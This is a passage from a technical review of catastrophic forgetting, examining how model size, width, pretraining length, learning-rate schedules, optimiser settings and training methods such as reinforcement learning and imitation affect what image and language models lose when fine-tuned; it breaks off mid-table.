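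Lee (2024), in *The Impact of Model Size on Catastrophic Forgetting in Online Continual Learning*, tested that harder version by training ResNets from scratch on the ten CIFAR-10 categories, two at a time, with one shared head and a replay memory of 500 pictures. Final accuracy was 54% for a slimmed-down ResNet18, 37% for the standard ResNet18 and 30% for the larger ResNet50. The larger networks probably did worse partly because they learned more slowly, since training was brief and forgetting didn't rise steadily with size. Still, nothing in the result suggests that a bigger network would have solved the problem.

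The networks may also have had little to learn, because CIFAR-10 pictures look much like those in ImageNet21k. Ramasesh and colleagues estimated the resemblance by freezing a pretrained network and training only a new head. A ResNet101 trained this way reached 87% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 97% when all its weights could change. On house numbers it reached only 38%, compared with 90%. Larger networks forgot less even when both tasks consisted of house numbers, so the benefit of size extends to unfamiliar pictures.

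However, in an appendix to the same paper, the researchers tested the networks on ImageNet21k, the dataset used for pretraining, and the result was much less encouraging.

| Network | Accuracy after pretraining | After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 | After fine-tuning on house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 5.7 million parameters | 27.2% | 18.6% | 0.9% |
| Transformer, 19.6 million | 37.0% | 32.2% | 7.8% |
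| Transformer, 86.7 million | 47.7% | 43.0% | 30.2% |
| ResNet, 14 million | 37.9% | 12.3% | 0.01% |
| ResNet, 62.6 million | 44.6% | 20.8% | 0.3% |

Larger models forgot less here too, and among the transformers the difference was large. But even the largest transformer lost more than a third of its accuracy on the first task after learning to read digits, and the largest ResNet lost nearly all of its accuracy. The 19.6-million-parameter transformer kept far more than a ResNet three times its size, so parameter count was not the main factor.

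These numbers are more relevant to the dispute over scaling than the famous figure of half a percent. That figure is for a small task the network had learned a few hundred steps earlier, whereas a pretrained model is valuable mostly for what it learned during pretraining.

### Width without pretraining

Around the same time, *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* reported that increasing a network's size could reduce forgetting without any pretraining, provided that the network was made wider. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained a simple two-layer network on five tasks in turn, each using handwritten digits rotated further than in the last. Widening the network from 32 units per layer to 2,048 cut average forgetting from 36.9 percentage points to 26.7. On 20 small tasks drawn from CIFAR-100, making a ResNet eight times as wide cut average forgetting from 37.3 points to 29.4.

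Making the networks deeper did not reduce forgetting. At about 3.6 million parameters, a ResNet with 28 narrow layers forgot 36.2 points, while one with ten wide layers forgot 29.4. *Architecture Matters in Continual Learning* (2022) found the same contrast in standard ResNets, where wider versions forgot much less but deeper versions of equal width did not. This probably explains some of the apparent conflict with Ramasesh's control, which varied only depth.

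The gains from width also shrink quickly. Guha and Lakshman (2024), in *On the Diminishing Returns of Width for Continual Learning*, tested layers of up to 65,536 units and derived an upper bound on how much a network's answers on earlier tasks can change. The bound falls as W^−β, where W is the width and β depends on the data. It rests on an assumption, drawn from measurements, that weights in wider networks move less during training. The measurements gave β = 0.31 for rotated digits and 0.12 for rotated pictures of clothing, so halving the bound would take about nine times the width for the digits and over 300 times for the clothing.

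A more serious problem is that the benefit of width disappeared with longer training. Mirzadeh's networks saw each task's data only five times. In *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023) repeated the comparison with wide ResNets on three image collections, training them until they had fully learned each task, and found that forgetting no longer fell with width. They attribute the earlier benefit mainly to incomplete learning, which leaves a network with less accuracy to lose. That doesn't fit the original figures very well, since Mirzadeh's wider networks learned each new task better (87.5% against 81.1% on CIFAR-100) and still lost less accuracy. The effect of longer training still needs an explanation.

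### Lazy and rich training

Graldi and colleagues offer a convincing explanation. A network can fit a new task in a "lazy" way, barely changing its internal features, or in a "rich" way, by building new ones. Which happens depends partly on how the designer scales the output as the network gets wider.

Suppose a layer has N units and the output is their weighted sum divided by √N. Each unit then has to change by only about 1/√N to move the output by 1, because N such changes, each divided by √N, add up to 1. In a layer a hundred times wider, each unit changes a tenth as much, which is why dividing by √N makes wide networks lazy. If the designer divides by N instead, each unit must change by about the same amount at any width, so wide networks stay rich.

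The researchers trained ResNets both ways on a sequence of CIFAR-10 tasks, and width reduced forgetting only under the first scaling. They measured forgetting relative to the accuracy a network had reached, which avoids the problem Wenger raised. They also reran Wenger's experiment and found that longer training made the networks less lazy. Mirzadeh's five passes had apparently been too few for the features to change much.

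A lazy network learns each task less well because it can't build new features. Graldi and colleagues varied the amount of feature learning on a continuous scale from 0 (fully lazy) to 1 (fully rich) and got the best final accuracy at about 0.1. Above that, forgetting rose sharply and extra width didn't help. But in ordinary training on shuffled data, more width and more feature learning both kept lowering the error. So a developer who tunes a network for ordinary training may choose settings under which extra width doesn't reduce forgetting.

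Feature learning and width worked together in one case, when each task had many categories, such as 40 at a time. The features from the first task were then good enough for the later ones, so the network learned richly at first and became lazy on its own, and wider networks forgot less. The authors call this the pretraining effect, and it agrees with Ramasesh's earlier findings. It may also explain the forgetting caused by training on house numbers, since frozen features were nearly useless for reading them and the networks had to change a great deal.

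Work on robots has since tested the idea on much more capable systems. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) studied models that convert camera images and written instructions into movements. The models learned ten simulated tasks in turn. Without replay, the success rates of two large pretrained models on earlier tasks fell by 56 to 76 percentage points on average. When the researchers stored a fifth of each old task's data and mixed it into later training, the average change ranged from a loss of 8 points to a gain of 7.

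To isolate the effect of pretraining, they also trained one of the two designs from scratch. With that much replay, this version also forgot little, but it succeeded only 66% of the time, against 86% for the pretrained version. Forgetting did differ with only 2% of the old data, when the pretrained models lost 10 to 20 points and small networks trained from scratch lost 40 to 50.

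## Language models of different sizes fine-tuned on new material

Some studies find that larger language models forget less when developers fine-tune them, others find that they forget more, and one that tests models of up to 80 billion parameters finds no consistent trend. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the experiments hold fixed. Researchers can give every model the same number of training examples, stop training each model when it reaches its best score on the new material, or compare only models that have learned the new task equally well. A larger model usually learns more from the same examples, so these methods can lead to different conclusions about the same models.

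### Early evidence that larger models forget more

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) presented an early challenge to the results from image classifiers in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*. They trained four versions of the language model BLOOMZ, with 1.1 to 7.1 billion parameters, on five writing tasks in turn, such as simplifying text and writing headlines. All four versions had the same learning rate and went through the training examples three times. After each task, the researchers tested the model's general abilities and averaged the percentage drops from its original scores.

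The drops were mostly bigger in larger models. On MMLU, the exam in 57 subjects, the average drop was 9.5% for the smallest model and 18.4% for the largest. The corresponding drops were 6.7% and 13.6% on reasoning tests, and 18.0% and 26.8% on reading comprehension.

But the smallest model had little to lose on MMLU, where guessing among four options gives 25%. It scored 27.2% before the new training and 23.8% after. The largest fell from 33.1% to 25.6%, losing nearly all of its margin over guessing. Reading comprehension is a fairer test because all four models started well above 25%. On that test, the smallest model lost 81% of its margin over guessing and the largest lost 66%, so by this measure the larger model forgot less. Luo and colleagues themselves suggest that the trend may reflect the larger models' higher starting scores.

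A model's earlier training could also matter more than its size. LLaMA, with 7 billion parameters, lost 31% on the reasoning tests, while Alpaca, the same model after general training in following instructions, lost under 8%. Such training does not reliably prevent these losses, though. BLOOMZ, a version of BLOOM trained to follow instructions, lost twice as much on these tests as BLOOM did.

*The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) also found that larger models forget more, and found this more consistently and over a wider range of sizes. It suggests that larger models forget less mainly when they train on large datasets, as when a developer continues pretraining on new text, and that fine-tuning on a small dataset can make them forget more than smaller models do.

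In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, Kalajdzievski (2024) fine-tuned a single model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The number of added weights varied 32-fold between runs but hardly affected the relation between learning and forgetting. Forgetting rose linearly as the loss on the new data fell. Each 0.1-nat drop in that loss came with about 0.17 nats of forgetting when the model trained on instructions and 0.11 nats when it trained on recent news.

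Kalajdzievski inferred that larger models forget more mainly because they learn the new material better. This is plausible, but an experiment on one model can't test it. His measure of forgetting also counts any departure from the original model's predictions, including improvements. On a set of hard science questions, accuracy fell only from 54.1% to 52.0% after the instruction training, though the model changed about a third of its answers, so at least nearly half of the changes did no harm. The drop in refusals was more clearly damage. The original model refused 32 of 50 harmful requests, and the version trained on instructions refused 16.

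### A scaling law for forgetting

The most systematic evidence that size helps comes from *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025), by Bethune, Grangier and colleagues at Apple. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, on web text, then fine-tuned them on 12 kinds of text, such as scientific papers, legal opinions and emails, with 300,000 to 30 million tokens of each. They also varied how much of the original pretraining data they mixed in, from none to 5%, for a total of 1,500 runs. They scored each run at the point where the model best predicted unseen text of the new kind, which is where a developer would normally stop training.

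The loss on the original pretraining text after fine-tuning closely followed

L = L₀ + A·D^β / ((1 + Bp)N)^α + E,

where L₀ is the loss before fine-tuning, D the number of distinct new tokens, N the number of parameters and p the fraction of replay. The other letters are constants, which the researchers fitted separately for each kind of text. More new data raises the loss because the model trains for longer before reaching its best point, and so moves further from where it began. Replay has the same effect in the formula as making the model larger by a factor of 1 + Bp.

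For scientific papers from arXiv, the constants are A = 1,523, B = 544, α = 0.74, β = 0.30 and E = 0.06. With 30 million new tokens, A·D^β is about 267,000. N^α is about 430,000 for the smallest model and 5.5 million for the largest, so the middle term is 0.62 nats for the smallest and 0.05 nats for the largest. With 1% replay, 1 + Bp is 6.44, and 6.44^0.74 is about 4, so replay cuts both figures to about a quarter. The same calculation gives quite different results for two other kinds of text.

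| New text (30 million tokens) | 41 million parameters | The same with 1% replay | 1.27 billion parameters | The same with 1% replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Mathematics problems | 1.76 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.005 |
| Wikipedia | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Mathematics problems are the least like ordinary web text, so fine-tuning on them causes the most forgetting, and replay helps most there. Wikipedia resembles the models' earlier training data, so there is less forgetting for replay to prevent.

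The constant E adds 0.05 or 0.06 nats in every case, and neither size nor replay reduces it. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to the learning rate, which had fallen very low by the end of pretraining and which they raised again for fine-tuning. More training on the original data would have had a similar effect. With E included, 1% replay reduces the smallest model's total increase on scientific papers from 0.68 nats to 0.22, and the largest model's from 0.11 to 0.07. Bethune and colleagues state in their summary that 1% replay prevents forgetting, which is close to true for the largest model but not for the smallest.

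An increase of 0.11 nats is substantial for a large model, because its loss is hard to reduce. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, giving Chinchilla ten times as many parameters would have lowered its loss by only about 0.045 nats. The comparison is rough because the datasets differ, but Bethune and colleagues make a similar point. Their smallest models lost up to 80% of the progress they had made in pretraining. The larger ones lost a much smaller share, but it would take more computing time to replace.

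The formula supports the scaling view within the range it covers. On scientific papers, ten times as many parameters would offset about 290 times as much new data. But the researchers scaled parameters and pretraining data together, at roughly 100 tokens per parameter, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The two largest models also had a learning rate less than a third of the others', which probably reduced their forgetting. The learning rate alone is unlikely to explain the trend, because when the researchers fitted the formula to only the three smallest models, which shared a learning rate, it predicted the final losses of the other two with an average error of 0.83%. But on a loss of 3 nats, that error is 0.025 nats, which is half of the formula's middle term for the largest model on scientific papers.

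*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) comes closer to separating the effects of size and pretraining. It finds that larger models trained on fewer tokens are easier to fine-tune, so more parameters and more pretraining data may have opposite effects. It also finds that text generated by the model can replace the original data in replay with no loss of performance. This matters to companies that fine-tune another developer's model, since they rarely have its original training data.

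### Why learning Korean damages English

In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) tested much larger models and reached a less favourable conclusion about size. They trained Pythia models on 40 million tokens of Korean, without replay, and measured how much the loss rose on English text and code.

| Parameters | Learning rate | Forgetting (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 0.00003 | 1.45 |
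| 410 million | 0.0001 | 0.66 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.0001 | 0.47 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.00003 | 0.11 |
| 12 billion | 0.00003 | 0.10 |

Forgetting fell steeply with size, but Han and colleagues argue that the largest models were "underfed". All five trained on the same amount of Korean, so the largest saw about 29 times fewer tokens per parameter than the 410-million-parameter model. To test this explanation, the researchers gave the two largest models 160 million tokens. Between the 40-million and 160-million marks, forgetting rose from 0.24 to 0.31 nats in the 6.9-billion-parameter model and from 0.04 to 0.08 in a single run of the largest. (These runs used different learning-rate schedules from those in the table, and the largest model also had a lower rate, so the figures aren't directly comparable.)

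Han and colleagues conclude that larger size delays forgetting but doesn't prevent it. Their evidence is fairly weak. In both models, most of the increase in forgetting came before 80 million tokens, and forgetting had levelled off by the end at a level far below that of the small models. The 12-billion-parameter model would need over 300 million tokens to match even the 1.4-billion-parameter model's ratio of tokens to parameters. There is better evidence that a given model forgets more when it is trained on more new data. When the 410-million-parameter model trained on code, forgetting rose from 0.32 nats after 40 million tokens to 1.27 after 400 million.

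Differences in learning rate make the apparent benefit of size harder to interpret. The researchers trained nearly every model at the rate that taught it the most Korean, and this rate was lower for the two largest models. In the 410-million-parameter model, raising the rate from 0.00003 to 0.0001 quadrupled forgetting on the code task. Between 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, forgetting of the material learned before Korean fell by a factor of 4.3, and the lower rate could account for most of that drop.

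The paper's explanation of how the forgetting happens is more convincing. A language model stores a row of weights, called an output embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. To score a possible next token t, the model multiplies that token's row w_t by h, a list of numbers that represents the text so far. It then converts the scores into probabilities. If t did come next, the gradient for its row is (p_t − 1)h, where p_t is the probability the model gave t, and the update raises t's score. If another token came next, the gradient is p_t·h, and the update lowers t's score. Every update therefore lowers the score of an English word that never appears in the Korean text. These updates are tiny because p_t is tiny, but nearly all of them point in the same direction.

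Under the simple training rule, tiny gradients cause tiny changes. But most developers train language models with Adam, which divides each gradient by its recent typical size. The step is roughly η·m/(√v + ε), where m is the recent average of the gradient, √v is its typical size, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. When the gradient is steady, m equals the gradient and √v equals its size. With the usual ε of 10⁻⁸, a steady gradient of 10⁻⁷ therefore produces 91% of a full step, almost as much as a gradient ten thousand times larger. So the rows for absent English words drift steadily, even though the training data contain no information about them.

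Han and colleagues confirmed this by freezing parts of the models during training. In five models from several families, freezing the output weights with the smallest gradients removed 31% to 51% of the forgetting without reducing learning. Freezing the corresponding input weights made almost no difference. They then raised ε to 10⁻⁴ for the output weights alone, so that a steady gradient of 10⁻⁷ would produce only 0.1% of a full step. This removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting across seven models, including 65% in the largest, and generally left learning intact.

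This result counts against Konduru's argument that better optimisation would not remove the conflict between new goals and old abilities. About half of the damage came from an optimiser setting rather than from real competition between Korean and English. But the fix has to be made during training. Correcting the drifted rows afterwards recovered less than 5% of what the models had lost, although other recovery methods may do better.

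The explanation also applies mainly to new text with a different vocabulary. When the models trained on English instructions, the same change removed only 6% to 15% of the forgetting, because most of the damage was elsewhere in the network. Replay was less effective for Korean than expected from the Apple results. Mixing in 1% of other text removed 28% of the forgetting in one model and 38% in another. Combining replay with the higher ε removed 80% and 74%, respectively.

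### The same training for models of 4 to 80 billion parameters

A single score can hide which abilities a model has lost. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) therefore used 28 benchmarks to test seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters. The benchmarks covered knowledge, reasoning and behavior, such as how readily a model answers and how well it keeps track of a conversation. The researchers trained all the models on the same legal or medical data with the same settings.

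The researchers found no consistent relation between size and forgetting. An 80-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on legal data improved slightly on a test of general knowledge, but its performance across languages fell by 16%. The model family often mattered more than size. After training on legal answers, a measure of verbosity fell by 39% for the Gemma model and 36% for Llama, compared with 3% for Qwen. Some of these changes may be harmless, since a model that learns from short legal answers should give shorter ones.

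The result is less negative for scaling than it first appears, because the patterns Thede and colleagues did find favoured larger models. Smaller models lost more accuracy in citing sources, and losses in mathematics, in covering the main points of an answer and in keeping to a required format occurred mainly in small and medium-sized models. The study had only two or three models in each family, so it could easily have missed a modest trend. It also doesn't compare the models at equal performance on the new task, so a model may have forgotten little because it learned little.

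The training method made a larger and more consistent difference. In a comparison with matched data, training models to imitate example answers reduced scores by about 13% on average. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, reduced them by less than 3%.

### Reinforcement learning and imitation at equal performance

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared two training methods at equal performance on the new task. Imitation training teaches a model to reproduce answers from someone else, while reinforcement learning has it learn from its own attempts. The researchers used both to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter robot model to pick up a can.

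The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and plotted the best combinations of new-task and old-task performance each method achieved, much as Ramasesh and colleagues had done for image classifiers. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the new task while hardly changing scores on six benchmarks of older abilities, including MMLU, whereas imitation lowered those scores as it raised accuracy on the new task. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even small gains from imitation came with a sharp loss of older abilities.

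To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues built a small experiment that they could repeat hundreds of times. They pretrained a simple network on 500 pictures of handwritten digits and 500 pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. In the digit task, a picture could have several correct labels. For a picture of a 4, any even digit was correct.

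The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned networks' predictions on the new task. A curve fitted to the divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R²), regardless of training method. Measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for only 34% to 58%. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the remainder to noise in their estimates, though it could have other causes.

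Equally good solutions can differ in divergence. Suppose a network gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1 when it sees a 4, and any even digit counts as correct. It could become perfectly accurate by giving each of the five even digits a probability of 0.2, or by always answering 0. The divergence of a new distribution q from an old one p is Σ q ln(q/p), which is ln 2 (0.69 nats) for the even split and ln 10 (2.30 nats) for always answering 0.

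Reinforcement learning tends towards the even split because it only adjusts the probabilities of answers the network already gives. Imitation goes wherever the example answers lead, and in one version of the experiment every even digit had the label 0. The researchers proved, for a simplified setting, that reinforcement learning finds the perfectly accurate solution with the smallest divergence from the starting point. (The proof concerns the divergence of the new model from the old, while the best predictor was the divergence in the other direction. In the small experiment, both predicted forgetting well.)

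Two further tests show that forgetting depends on the answers a model trains on. When the researchers chose the digit labels to minimise divergence, a network trained to imitate them forgot even less than one trained by reinforcement learning. Imitating the answers of a network already trained by reinforcement learning worked as well as reinforcement learning itself. In the main language-model experiments, the example answers came from other models, DeepSeek R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry. Some of the forgetting may therefore have come from learning to write like a different model. A developer might avoid some of it by choosing example answers close to what the model would have written itself.

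These results also qualify the straight-line relationship Kalajdzievski found between learning and forgetting. He concluded that forgetting was unavoidable at a given level of performance, but all his runs on any one dataset used the same example answers and the same kind of training. Shenfeld and colleagues found that models could reach the same performance with very different amounts of forgetting.

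### Size at equal performance

In an appendix, Shenfeld and colleagues repeated the chemistry experiment with Qwen models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The larger models started with better general abilities, but the trade-off was the same at every size, and each model lost a substantial part of its older performance in reaching high accuracy in chemistry. This is the most direct evidence against the idea that size alone prevents forgetting, because it answers the objection that larger models forget more only when they learn more. However, the experiment covered only one task, one training method (imitation) and a less than fivefold range of sizes.

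The later paper *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) disputes how much forgetting imitation has to cause. It found that, with suitable training settings, imitation could achieve similar gains on new tasks with little or no forgetting. The main findings also held for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, where badly chosen settings still caused catastrophic forgetting. Most of the losses were on tests where the model has to write something, such as code or a mathematical solution. The learning rate is one of the settings that matter. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) reports that simply lowering it reduced forgetting but left models less accurate on the new task.

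Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning also causes less forgetting in models larger than the 3-billion-parameter one. Thede and colleagues tried it on their medium-sized models (8 to 14 billion parameters) and found that it caused about as little forgetting on average as preference training. Some of these models became noticeably worse at following instructions and required formats. The study did not compare the methods at equal performance on the new task, so it only loosely supports the *RL's Razor* result.

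Minimising divergence is also less useful when the new task requires a large change. If a model already answers correctly with probability s, the smallest divergence that makes it always correct is −ln s, which is 0.11 nats when s is 90% but 4.6 nats when s is 1%. When Han and colleagues penalised a model for moving away from its original predictions while it learned Korean, the penalty removed 96% of the forgetting but also at least 95% of the learning. By contrast, *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay* combined such a penalty with replay and largely eliminated forgetting while still allowing the model to learn its new tasks. Such a penalty probably works best when the model can already do much of what the task requires.

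The Korean experiments also suggest that forgetting depends on more than divergence on the new task. Raising ε roughly halved the damage to English and code, while the models learned about as much Korean as they did with the lower ε. If forgetting depended only on how far the predictions on Korean text moved, raising ε would have had to reduce that movement a great deal without reducing what the models learned.

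The formula −ln s does suggest one way scale could help. A more capable model usually starts with a higher chance of answering correctly, so reinforcement learning needs to change it less. This may partly explain why developers can add long stages of reinforcement learning to today's largest models without destroying what they learned in pretraining. But reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the model sometimes produces. To teach a fact or a language that the model has almost no chance of getting right, a developer still needs to train it on new text, which can cause forgetting.

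## OLMo-1B, a model that more pretraining made harder to fine-tune

More pretraining data lowers a model's loss, but it can also make the model easier to damage. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* using OLMo-1B, a language model of about a billion parameters with public checkpoints from throughout its pretraining. They took six checkpoints, trained on about 40 billion to 3 trillion tokens, and fine-tuned each on 180,000 instructions with model responses. They chose the best learning rate for each checkpoint.

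Before fine-tuning, OLMo-1B kept improving until the end of pretraining. After fine-tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did about 3% worse than the 2.3-trillion-token version on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares two models' answers to the same instruction, and about 2% worse on ARC, a set of school science questions. Overall, it performed at the level of the 1.5-trillion-token version, from halfway through pretraining.

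Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining, a strong name for a drop of two or three percent. The drop also depended on the task. When they taught the checkpoints to answer questions about images, longer pretraining kept improving the new skill but increased the damage to older ones. In image classifiers, however, Ramasesh and colleagues had found that longer pretraining reduced forgetting.

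### Noise, progressive sensitivity and the turning point

All six checkpoints came from a single run with a falling learning rate, so the later ones had seen more data but also had a lower rate, and comparing them cannot separate the two effects. The researchers therefore pretrained models of 15, 30 and 90 million parameters from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens. They used a separate run for each token budget and lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of each run.

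Springer and colleagues first added random Gaussian noise to these models' weights, a kind of damage unrelated to any task. They scaled the noise in each layer to the typical size of that layer's weights before pretraining began, so every checkpoint received the same amount. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, on ordinary web text. The same noise raised perplexity more in models that had been pretrained for longer, which they call progressive sensitivity.

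Early in pretraining, a model improves faster than its sensitivity grows, so even the noisy version gets better. Later, the improvement slows while the damage from the noise keeps growing, and the noisy version gets worse. Its perplexity therefore follows a U-shaped curve as pretraining tokens increase. The researchers call the bottom of the U the inflection point. With more noise, it occurs after fewer tokens.

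A linear model in the same paper shows how the U can arise. It has two layers of width d and learns features one at a time, starting with the strongest. Learning a feature of strength σ removes σ² from the squared error. But the network stores that feature as weights of size √σ in both layers, and each layer's weights amplify the noise in the other. If the noise has variance γ², this adds 2dγ²σ to the expected error. The net change in expected error is σ(2dγ² − σ), so learning the feature lowers the error only if σ is greater than 2dγ².

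If 2dγ² is 1 and the features have strengths of 3, 2 and 0.5, learning them in turn changes the noisy model's error by −6, −2 and +0.25. Without noise, learning the third feature would have lowered the error by 0.25. In this model, longer pretraining eventually adds only weak features, which raise the error overall once something disturbs the weights.

Like noise, fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate did more harm to the 30-million-parameter models that had been pretrained longer, even though it moved all the models' weights by about the same distance. A lower learning rate can compensate for this, but it didn't always. Even when the researchers chose the best rate for each new task, long pretraining eventually worsened perplexity on web text after fine-tuning on mathematics, code and two classification tasks. On two of the classification tasks, it also worsened results on the new task itself.

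### Whether larger models are exempt

Springer and colleagues saw no such decline in models with 7 billion parameters and up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. Larger models may not decline this way, but it is at least as likely that these had not been trained for long enough. OLMo-1B began to decline after about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 per parameter. For a 7-billion-parameter model, 3 trillion tokens is only about 430 per parameter. If the decline depends on that ratio, a model of that size would start to decline at about 17.5 trillion tokens.

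The experiments don't establish that the ratio of pretraining tokens to parameters determines the turning point, which also moves with the fine-tuning task and the learning rate. Researchers have compared these results with a proposed law for the onset of plasticity loss. The question matters in practice because developers train small models, which are cheaper to run, for a very long time. Meta pretrained its Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, or almost 1,900 per parameter, which is not far from where OLMo-1B began to decline.

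### Sharpness and the falling learning rate

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that the main cause is the falling learning rate rather than the amount of data alone. Their explanation depends on sharpness, which measures how strongly the loss curves upwards around a model's weights in the direction where it curves most. Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, a table of the loss's second derivatives for every pair of weights.

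The loss is nearly flat at the end of pretraining, so a small change to the weights affects it mainly through its curvature. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, therefore estimate forgetting as half the squared distance that fine-tuning moves the weights, times the curvature in that direction. Moving the weights by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.05 if the curvature is 10, and by 0.2 if it is 40.

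The learning rate limits how sharp a model can become. If the loss is ½λw², where λ is the curvature, or sharpness, the gradient is λw, and one training step with learning rate η changes w to (1 − ηλ)w. When λ is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum and ends further from it than before, so training cannot settle in a region sharper than 2/η. A learning rate of 0.01 sets the limit at 200, and lowering the rate to 0.001 raises it to 2,000. Language models train with more complicated methods, so the limit may not apply to them exactly.

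Rofin and colleagues tested the idea on SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, and Apertus, which has 8 billion. The developers of both models had kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it only near the end. In both models, estimated sharpness stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply once the rate began to fall. In SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point in pretraining. The amount of data doesn't easily explain that jump, because it had been growing steadily throughout.

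The evidence is still only a correlation. The researchers continued SmolLM3's pretraining for 2,000 steps, once with a constant learning rate and once with one that fell to zero. Sharpness fell slightly in both runs, contrary to their prediction. They suggest that the runs were too short or that their different training data interfered. Computing the Hessian of a large model is impractical, so they estimated sharpness by adding noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions changed. This is close to the original noise test, so it shows when sensitivity rises but is weaker evidence about why.

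The falling learning rate also can't easily explain the results from the small models, because their sensitivity still grew with the number of tokens even though their rates had all fallen to zero. One possible answer is that a longer run spends more steps at low learning rates, which gives sharpness more time to grow. Curvature may not be a complete explanation either. Springer and colleagues found that large changes to the weights did considerably more damage than a curvature-based formula predicts, while Watts and colleagues found that their version of the formula usually overestimated the damage.

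### Smaller steps in fine-tuning

The learning rate has the opposite effect during fine-tuning, where lowering it usually protects old abilities. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models of about a billion parameters at a range of rates. Among versions with the same loss on the fine-tuning data, those trained in smaller steps did better on six tests of general ability. Doubling the size of a step roughly doubled how far the model's internal features drifted but less than doubled the drop in loss, so many small steps can reach the same loss with less drift. However, equal loss on the training examples doesn't show that the models had learned the new task equally well.

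Other experiments measured performance on the new task directly. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* reports that Lin and colleagues (2026) had already found that smaller learning rates could reduce the loss of general abilities with similar performance on the new task. In one of the paper's own experiments, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to use software tools. A lower learning rate and smaller batches lowered its performance on the new task by 1.03 percentage points but preserved 9.27 points on older abilities.

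Not every task has such a good tradeoff. On questions from the American bar exam, the same model could gain 23.3 points while losing 9.9 points elsewhere. With settings that kept the loss within 2 points, it gained only 7.3. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* reports a similar tradeoff for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model learning Galician. Standard fine-tuning lowered its scores on four general tests by 14.3 points on average, and a small learning rate by only 0.7. But the small learning rate also reduced the model's score in head-to-head comparisons with the original model on Galician, from 89% to 77.5%.

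A lower learning rate can even do more harm. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), researchers briefly trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on examples of reasoning. Its score for following instructions fell from 64.2% to 54.3% at the higher learning rate and to 40.5% at one-fifth of that rate. At the lower rate, the model also learned less mathematics, and a second pass through the data barely improved its instruction-following.

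Developers can't yet detect the problem from the new task alone. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* tracked how far the weights moved and how the new task's loss changed, but neither measure distinguished the runs with catastrophic forgetting from the others. Developers therefore also have to test old abilities, although three well-chosen tests led to the same choice of settings as the full set of nine.

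### A law of scaling or a choice of schedule

The harm looks more like a fixable result of how developers pretrain models than a law of scaling. The best evidence comes from changing the pretraining method but not the amount of data. Watts and colleagues used sharpness-aware minimisation, which moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss, calculates the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. This favours weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much.

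They compared this method with standard training on models of 20 to 150 million parameters. After 192 billion tokens of pretraining, fine-tuning a standard 60-million-parameter model on code raised its loss on the kind of text it was pretrained on by about 0.5 nats. With the sharpness-aware method, the increase was about 0.1 nats at the same loss on code. The advantage grew with the amount of pretraining, as expected if the method counteracts overtraining. Sharpness still increased with more data, but more slowly than with standard training.

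Raising the peak learning rate also reduced forgetting, as did lowering the rate only over the last 5% of training instead of the last 20%, though both of these simpler changes could make the model worse before fine-tuning. The researchers then applied the sharpness-aware method to OLMo-2-1B for 50 billion tokens, after 4 trillion tokens of ordinary pretraining. This reduced forgetting by 22% to 35% on three fine-tuning datasets but didn't help on a fourth, about music. The model's average benchmark score before fine-tuning was 42.9, against 43.2 with the standard method. Sharpness-aware steps take about twice as much computation as ordinary ones, but using them only for the last tenth of training adds about 10% to the total.

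In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) went further and never lowered the learning rate. They compared this approach with the best of several standard schedules, using models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters.

| Parameters | Loss before fine-tuning | Benchmark average before | Benchmark average after |
|---|---|---|---|
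| 1 billion | 0.071 nats worse | 1.7 points worse | 0.3 points better |
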